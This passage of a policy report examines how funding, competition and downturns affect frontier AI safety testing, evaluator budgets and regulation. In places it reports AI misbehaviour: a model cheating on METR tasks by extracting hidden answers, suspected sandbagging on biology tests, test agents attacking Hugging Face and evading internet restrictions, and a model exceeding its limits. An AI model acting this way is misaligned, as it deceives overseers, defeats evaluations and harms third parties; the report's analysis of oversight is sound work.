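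AI harms are also harder to trace. After the Tempe crash, investigators had a damaged car and a record of what its software had done in the final seconds. A company that loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn whether an AI model wrote it, which model it was, or whether another week of testing would have made a difference. Cruise was punished within weeks, but an AI developer's punishment could take years, and a developer struggling to survive has little reason to care about penalties that far off. A developer that fears a spectacular incident with an obvious source, however, has the same reason to be careful as an airline that fears a crash.

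Closing the company also does less to protect the public when the product is an AI model. Argo's cars stopped driving when the company closed. If a failed developer had published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy could keep using it, and the developer would no longer be there to fix its faults. If the developer had kept the weights private, whoever bought its assets could put the model back on sale, perhaps without the staff who knew the test results.

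## How long are frontier AI models tested before release, and what changes that?

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, it gave some testers of its o3 model less than a week. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the evidence consists mostly of remarks by outside evaluators and a few press reports. There is too little evidence to measure how a downturn affects testing, but the dates show that developers usually had plenty of money when they chose to hurry or to wait.

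### Testing periods since 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. According to its system card, more than 50 outside experts tried to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. But the center had access only to early versions and could not train them further to bring out hidden abilities. The released version could handle longer texts, so the tests may have understated what it could do.

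When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it had a formal procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. That July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed this testing into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. The reported week covers only part of the testing. According to the system card, outside testers worked on GPT-4o in stages from early March to late June, continuing after the launch.

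The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test o3. It also reported complaints that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that the versions were practically identical and that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. This account is the best evidence that a week can be too short, although testers in 2025 had a better idea of what to look for.

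METR's statements are firmer evidence than anonymous complaints. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release, and GPT-5 four weeks before. A dash in the table means unknown.

| Model and release | Who tested it | Known testing time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI, outside experts, METR's predecessor | About six months | Early versions, for METR's predecessor |
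| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | One week for catastrophic risks | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier version |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI and outside groups | Less than a week for some | Earlier versions, for some tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, Apollo Research | — | Early version, for Apollo |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms | — | — |
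| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | — | Earlier version, for some of the analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | Final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, AI Security Institute | At least 27 days | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI, AI Security Institute, three private groups | — | Version without cyber guardrails, for the institute |

METR's access grew from one week to four between February and August 2025, so these figures don't show a steady decline. Four weeks matches the EU code's example of 20 working days, and the code began to apply that August. OpenAI may have had other reasons for allowing more time, though.

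The periods also measure different things. GPT-4's six months cover all the work by OpenAI and its outside experts, whereas GPT-5's four weeks cover one evaluator's work, and OpenAI's own staff presumably had the model for longer. GPT-6 Astra's 27 days run from 7 August, when OpenAI publicly warned that the model might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, to the first release on 3 September. OpenAI must have started testing before that warning.

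Most published information concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer, always one of these two companies. Some reports came too late to affect a release. METR published its findings on GPT-4o almost three months after the model went on sale, though its more recent reports on OpenAI's models have generally appeared on launch day.

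Testers' access to models has improved more clearly than the time they get to test them. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In 2023, METR's predecessor had to work with early versions of GPT-4. METR can therefore learn more in a week than it could then, so the length of an evaluation is now a weaker guide to its quality.

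Testing time is hardest to determine for models that developers keep for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, which had finished training between July and October 2026. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the oldest had been finished for more than three months. Anthropic's staff were also using these models in their research, so a long wait before public release may reflect internal use rather than testing.

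### Can automated tests make up for lost time?

Automated tests can be fast, as OpenAI says. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing. Twelve such attempts would take more than a week in sequence, but evaluators running them in parallel could finish in a day or two, for about $2,000.

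Building the test took far longer than running it. The institute could build the test before it had the model, so the five months didn't have to delay anyone's release. But the institute had to guess what future models would be able to do, and its guess was wrong within the year. If a model always passes a test, the results show only that the model is at least that capable, and the institute believes the true level is higher. To find the limit, the institute would need a harder test, which it couldn't build in the last week before a launch.

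People also have to interpret the results. METR tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate is 11 hours if it counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and faster computers would only have produced them sooner.

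Testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's simpler tests of biological knowledge showed a slight decline from the previous model, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Another round of testing might have settled this, but OpenAI released the model and published both results. It was also still rewording the section on AI self-improvement on launch day, which suggests that it rushed the document, though it did not necessarily rush the tests.

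Automation helps least with repairs, because faster tests don't reduce the time engineers need to fix a model. For example, OpenAI found that its new models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so it adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem.

Outside testers can't answer some questions before a release, however many weeks they have. METR warns that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it, and says that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, which METR did not verify independently. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's reports on that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, although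 METR says they did not change its conclusions about the latter.

### Why some releases slowed down in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. On 3 September that year, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

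The main Astra rollout took days instead of months, so releasing the model in stages added little to the testing period. OpenAI left out users on its free and cheapest plans, which limits misuse but also saves computing power.

The longer delays followed security incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

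A pause that covers evaluation as well as training can delay a release without giving testers more time. OpenAI's September pause covered both, so testers lost access along with everyone else. Engineers could still use the time to improve the systems that contain and monitor a model during tests, which makes later testing safer.

Test results stopped one release altogether. According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said a few weeks earlier that the company must be willing to withhold further scaling when it isn't confident about safety. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for a new flagship model. OpenAI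 therefore lost less by acting on the results than a developer with one finished model and no replacement would.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pre-training of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it still wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the training delay did not follow any incident.

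Of these steps, the release pause most directly gives testers more time with a finished model. During the training delay there is no new model to test, but Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This raises evaluation capacity if some of them work on testing. The scope of the release pause is unclear because Anthropic had released updated Fable and Mythos models only three weeks earlier.

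Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. This could become a short testing period before a particularly risky kind of internal use, but it slows research. In informal polls that METR collected, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Self-reported figures like these are unreliable, but they show why a research company would be reluctant to wait two weeks even if it lost no sales.

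Delaying only the public release can backfire. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the most dangerous period may be while a model is still inside the company, where it could help build a successor that nobody controls. A long delay would also leave the public and governments less aware of what AI can do. On this view, two weeks of testing before internal use could be worth more than two extra months before public release.

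### What Anthropic has promised

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. The company promised to define the next level of risk, and the warning signs for it, before training a model at the current level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without meeting the original promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy included thresholds for the next level.

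Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it narrowed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, gives similar reasoning. It says a slowdown would probably be good, but could make everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up, in a passage quoted in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*.

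The argument has some force, because if a careful developer stops for six months and a careless one takes the lead, the public may face a less tested model on the same date. But any developer, even one that is behind, can use this reasoning to justify continuing. A pledge that depends on having a lead also protects the public least when the race is closest, which is when the race models described earlier predict the least testing.

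Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It attributed this risk to the speed of AI-assisted research, not a shortage of money. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it may become less able to measure whether models behave as intended, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic already lacks the time to evaluate and safeguard its models.

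METR's findings make the warning more plausible. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a developer releases a model whenever its score has risen by a fixed amount, and that used to take six months, it would now take just over three. If testing and repairs still took two months, they would fill almost two-thirds of the time between releases instead of a third, and the pressure to shorten them would grow even though the developer had lost no money.

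The same review shows why outsiders shouldn't rely only on developers' own accounts. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also removed details from METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would have revealed commercially sensitive information and helped others go faster.

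In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. They could study a model while it is still in training, instead of waiting for a near-final version. If they start two months before training ends and the developer allows two weeks between the end of training and launch, they get ten weeks of work without delaying the release. If a downturn moved the launch forward by a week, they would lose a tenth of their time, while an evaluator who arrives at the end of training would lose half.

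Amodei's call to slow development was much less binding. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delays announced a month later went somewhat further, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is still less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. He says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and he wants legislation that would require testing and limit the speed of AI-driven research at every company.

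### Rivals, revenue, share sales and incidents

If lack of money were the main reason for hurried testing, testing periods should have been shortest when funding was scarce. The table shows the main decisions alongside the developers' finances. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from The Business Times and a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised.

| Decision | Money at the time | Other events |
|---|---|---|
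| Six months for GPT-4, 2022–23 | Venture funding fell in 2022; Microsoft announced a large investment in January 2023 | ChatGPT came out halfway through |
| One week for GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests, May 2024 | Investors eager to fund AI | Google's developer conference began the day after the launch |
| Days for some o3 testers, April 2025 | OpenAI had announced up to $40bn of funding two weeks earlier | Several rivals had released reasoning models |
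| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | It had announced $30bn of funding 12 days earlier | Rivals' models were close in ability |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August 2026 | Annual revenue rate above $40bn | Attack on Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn | The model failed internal tests |
| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | It had just raised a record sum from its listing | Its shares had fallen below the listing price a week earlier |

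Competition explains the difference in testing time better than funding does. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4, no company had yet shown that a chatbot could attract a mass market, but by 2024 OpenAI was timing its launches against Google's. The longest testing period did run through a funding downturn, and the shortest ones came during a boom. But one model is not enough evidence that scarce money lengthens testing, and OpenAI had a rich partner in Microsoft.

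Competition still affects how companies release models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims that its new flagship beats Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also announced a 20% cut in the price of text processed by the flagship. Because customers can compare models this easily, a company that delays a release by a few weeks can lose customers to a rival.

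Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This effect would probably weaken in a downturn, because developers that are laying people off have less need to impress recruits, and researchers who fear for their jobs are less likely to turn down an offer over a safety policy.

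The need for revenue is harder to connect to testing. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets. The company dropped some smaller projects to focus on coding and business customers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*. Two months later it gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it paused training. So the missed targets changed what OpenAI built but didn't stop it from improving an evaluator's access or accepting a delay. They may still have shortened tests that nobody has described.

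A planned share sale could make a developer more or less cautious, since investors want growth but dislike scandals. In early September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted their announcements. OpenAI limited access to Astra and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised updated models whose safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Anthropic was closer to listing its shares, which fits the idea that a sale encourages a friendlier tone towards customers. But the contrast could also reflect OpenAI's recent serious security incident and Anthropic's response to complaints that its models refused too many legitimate requests.

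Critics suspected that Anthropic's calls for restraint were part of the sales effort. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, called its June proposal for a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The November delays weaken that criticism, because Anthropic gave something up by making them. The October prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training a new model, which makes it less likely that Amodei held back bad news until investors had paid, even though he announced the November delays 11 days after the listing.

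Anthropic could also easily bear the cost, although Amodei calls the delays costly in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised sales by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion, less than half a per cent of the $216 billion in cash and expected proceeds described earlier. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, so its directors can defend a delay more easily than those of an ordinary company.

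Fear of incidents best explains the longest delays. OpenAI's pauses began soon after its agents caused trouble, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing how the model behaved. In the release-date model described earlier, an incident raises a developer's estimates of both the risk and the loss, so the developer tests for longer. Fear of lawsuits is less likely to have caused the August pause, because OpenAI announced the pause about a week before Alabama opened an investigation into the attack. Liability may matter more in future, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

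### Has the autumn sell-off changed any release?

No announced release, delay or policy change since AI shares peaked on 6 October 2026 can be firmly tied to a loss of funding. The nearest case is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is shorter than Amodei recommended. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models, but rivalry would explain it just as well. Anthropic also lengthened its delays while its shares were weak, whereas one would expect shorter delays if a falling share price had forced it to hurry.

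OpenAI has more reason to hurry. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the company has struggled to increase sales since September and is missing its internal targets ahead of a possible listing. During this period, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price than the previous flagship. The model replaced one that had failed its tests, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to launch it and an equally strong reason to test it carefully. Nobody can tell which reason had more influence on the release date without knowing how many days outside evaluators had with the model.

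## Who pays for safety evaluation, and what happens to the money in a downturn?

AI developers pay their in-house safety testers and supply their computing power. The big developers don't appear to publish what they spend on these teams. At Anthropic, testers presumably draw on the same pool of chips as training runs and paying customers. Donors, clients or taxpayers fund outside evaluators, but these evaluators usually still need a developer to give them access to an unreleased model.

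Non-profit evaluators rely mostly on donors. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", which is model access that the companies would normally charge for. The Audacious Project, a funding programme run by TED, gave METR about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work.

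Other evaluators do paid work for developers. Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds AI tests and tracks the industry's progress, gets most of its money from grants. But it has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and built a mathematics test with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* says the organization aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. A developer short of cash can end such a contract faster than it can dismiss its own testers, so outside evaluators would probably lose income first.

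Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million (about $480 million) and its staff at roughly 100, although the institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone. The Star doesn't say how many years the money covers, but even over ten years it would come to $48 million a year.

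*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2026 fiscal year budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at $11 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has asked Congress for $28 million for CAISI for 2027, and in the same request proposed cutting the budget of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress add. A government evaluator's budget doesn't fall automatically when AI shares do, and it can grow while the budget around it shrinks if politicians consider its work important enough.

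### The cuts of 2022–23

During the last technology slump, some companies cut safety staff to save money. Technology companies announced nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 by mid-February 2023, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams* (2023). Those who lost their jobs included people in responsible-AI teams, which try to keep AI products from harming people or treating them unfairly, and in trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on social media.

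| Company | Cuts to all staff | Known cuts to safety-related teams |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Under 5% | Ethics and society team: about 30 people in 2020, seven in October 2022, none after March 2023 |
| Google | About 6% | Jigsaw, a unit that works on misinformation and extremism: about a third |
| Meta | About a quarter | Responsible innovation team of about 20 dissolved; more than 300 moderators and other safety staff |
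| Twitter | More than half | Ethical AI team: from 17 people to one; all trust and safety staff: a third |

The Microsoft team's numbers come from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Most of the numbers for Google, Meta and Twitter's ethical AI team come from a CNBC report that AdExchanger (2023) summarised. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Twitter's owner gave the Australian regulator the trust and safety figure and also reported an 80% cut in safety engineers.

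Several of these teams shrank much more than their companies did, but the table probably exaggerates the difference because reporters wrote about the teams that companies cut and not the ones they left alone. Twitter's trust and safety staff as a whole shrank less than its total workforce did. Microsoft said it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI, and it moved most of the ethics and society team to other jobs in the company before laying off the rest. Across the industry, job losses in AI ethics were only in the dozens, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

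Nobody appears to have compared how often safety staff and other employees leave or lose their jobs across many companies. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, made this comparison for diversity staff, who also work in small teams that bring in no revenue. The Washington Times (2023) reported that at more than 600 companies that had laid people off, 33% of diversity staff left or lost their jobs in the year to December 2022, compared with 21% of other workers. Safety teams may have fared similarly, but the diversity figures can't establish that.

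The companies gave other reasons besides saving money. Microsoft attributed its 10,000 job cuts to the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). But when it shrank the ethics and society team in October 2022, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that the company's leaders were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast, according to a recording that Platformer obtained.

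Saving money is also an unlikely motive at Microsoft. Closing the team saved $2.1 million a year if each of its last seven members cost $300,000 (an invented figure). Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Competition explains this cut better than the downturn does, although the wider layoffs may have made it easier.

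Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had hired many experts outside engineering and wanted to restore a better balance, according to KTVZ. Twitter made its cuts after Elon Musk bought it, so the change of owner is as good an explanation as the economy. Twitch, a streaming platform that Amazon owns, cut its ethical AI team and made the teams building AI products responsible for problems such as bias, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*.

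Most of these teams moderated posts, fought misinformation or studied software already in use, rather than testing new AI models for dangerous abilities. Twitter's ethical AI team, for instance, worked on an algorithm that seemed to favour white faces when it cropped photographs.

Microsoft's team did the work closest to safety evaluation. Before the launch of Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model, Microsoft researchers found that prompts with an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in its first countries without doing so, but Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. If the employees are right, the team had the time and staff to find the problem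 but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

### FTX's collapse and Open Philanthropy's losses

Outside evaluators had a different problem in 2022, when two of the largest donors to AI safety lost money. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants.

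Some organisations also gave up money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was in a poor position to replace FTX's funding. Most of its money came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. That summer, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned support for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $500 million to $350 million. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and other long-term risks while it reconsidered its funding standards. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding.

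The pause was short at Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.0 million in June 2022, $0.2 million in February 2023 and $6.9 million that April. One organisation's grants can't show how the whole field fared, and nobody seems to have published a total for the evaluation work that lost FTX money. The recovery was partly luck, because Meta's shares doubled in the first four months of 2023. If they had stayed low for three years, Open Philanthropy would have found it much harder to fill the gap.

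### Donors who own AI shares

Donors are more generous now than in 2022. Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main donors, Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff. But many of the donors expected to fund future grants hold their wealth in AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny will shrink just as the need for it grows. Developers would then also have less money for their own testers.

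Anthropic's share price shows how large these swings can be. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds nearly 850 million of its shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Those shares were worth about $63 billion at the lowest price on 25 November and about $94 billion at the close on 1 December. Employees and founders have also made large pledges, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A slump before then would reduce the amount they could give.

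Little of this money may reach evaluators. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers, and METR's rules bar it from taking gifts from Anthropic employees. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but that sum covers medical research as well as AI safety. The foundation's shares are also harder to sell while OpenAI remains private, and Sam Altman said in September that the company would not list this year, according to Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

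*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that much of the funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets". It has been adding other donors, who gave over $200 million through it in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. These donors offer less protection against a downturn if they also own AI shares. Epoch AI is also exposed to a downturn because its donors and clients have ties to the AI industry and it invests part of its own money in AI and chip companies. It defends these investments by arguing that they gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most.

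According to the recruitment post, people who can judge grant applications are scarcer than money, whereas TNW assumes that evaluators are short of money. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit unused for another year. If donors already have more than they can spend well, a moderate fall in AI shares would mainly reduce their unspent money.

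A commenter on the post doubted that money was so plentiful and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could make good use of an extra $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, and that money from other donors is scarcer. An evaluator that has sensibly reduced its dependence on Coefficient could be hurt more by a downturn if its smaller donors have less in reserve.

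Published grants show no drop in funding since AI shares peaked on 6 October 2026. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million that month, almost as much as all its earlier listed grants to Epoch combined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $451,000. Both donors may have decided on these grants before prices fell. No evaluator appears to have announced layoffs or a cancelled grant since then, and Anthropic is moving staff into safety work. Because donors often commit money well in advance, any cuts would probably come when evaluators apply for new grants in 2027.

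### Fewer testers or cheaper ones

Suppose eight testers have a fixed programme that takes 48 tester-weeks. They finish in six weeks. If the evaluator loses a quarter of its staff, the remaining six need

$$\frac{48}{6} = 8 \text{ weeks},$$

which is a third longer. If the release date doesn't move, they complete only $6 \times 6 = 36$ tester-weeks in the six weeks available, and a quarter of the programme is left undone. How much this matters depends on what they drop. Skipping a test that every recent model has passed costs little, but testers who run out of time may have to skip whatever comes last, such as checking that a repair worked.

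An evaluator that loses 25% of its donations might not have to cut 25% of its testers, because a slump could also lower pay. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring, especially as the companies' pay offers soar. Suppose an evaluator employs eight testers at $500,000 each, or $4 million a year. If its budget falls to $3 million, it can keep all eight only if pay falls to $375,000. That could happen in a long slump, since AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which could lose value, but there is no sign yet that the autumn sell-off has lowered pay.

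Government institutes have more to gain, because they could hire from struggling companies without losing donations. Staff below the senior leaders at Britain's AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. If AI companies laid people off, the institutes might keep more of their experienced testers and attract new ones without raising pay. A government that froze hiring to save money couldn't recruit new testers.

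Cheaper computing would help less, at least for tests that cost as little to run as the British institute's hardest hacking exercise. Tests that need many more runs cost more, and Epoch AI received a separate $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. METR's computing costs could even rise in a slump if developers short of cash stopped giving it free tokens.

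## Do governments shorten safety reviews when the economy weakens?

Governments have loosened business rules in some downturns and tightened them after others. In 2020 President Trump told US agencies to look for rules they could waive to help the economy recover. But after the accounting scandals of 2001–02 and the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress passed two of the most demanding business laws in decades. The response seems to depend more on who gets blamed for a downturn than on how deep it is. No US government has faced this choice over frontier AI, because all the laws on testing it were passed after the last US recession.

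### Regulatory relief in 2020

Trump issued *Executive Order 13924* on 19 May 2020, after Americans had filed more than 36 million new unemployment claims in eight weeks. The order directed agencies to identify standards that "may inhibit economic recovery" and to consider waiving, changing or abolishing them. It also directed agencies to consider not penalising companies that had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to comply.

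The order did not shorten any safety review by itself. Agencies could act only within existing law, and their changes had to be consistent with protecting public health and safety. But the order covered recommendations and best practices in agency guidance as well as binding regulations. Under a similar order, an agency could easily drop a minimum testing period that existed only in guidance. If Congress had written the period into law, the agency couldn't abolish it but could stop penalising developers that ignored it.

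Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13927* (2020) on 4 June to speed up projects and their environmental reviews, on the grounds that unnecessary delays would keep millions of Americans out of work. Agencies had 30 days to list projects they could speed up, and had to report progress at least every 30 days after that. For environmental reviews, they had to make the fullest lawful use of emergency procedures, exemptions, existing analyses and shorter new ones. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, planned to sue over alleged violations of the Endangered Species Act, according to JD Supra.

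The NBER later determined that the recession had ended in April 2020, before Trump signed either order. Relief can also outlast the emergency, since the May order told agencies to consider which temporary waivers to make permanent. President Biden revoked the May order in February 2021 through the White House's *Executive Order 14018* (2021). Trump rescinded Biden's revocation in January 2025, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents.

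If a president responded to an AI slump in the same way, the June order would be the easier one to copy. A new version would speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and building these creates jobs. Shortening model tests would create hardly any jobs, so it would be harder to justify as a recovery measure.

### Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules

In July 2026, the European Union postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems under its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. For stand-alone systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to assess borrowers, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

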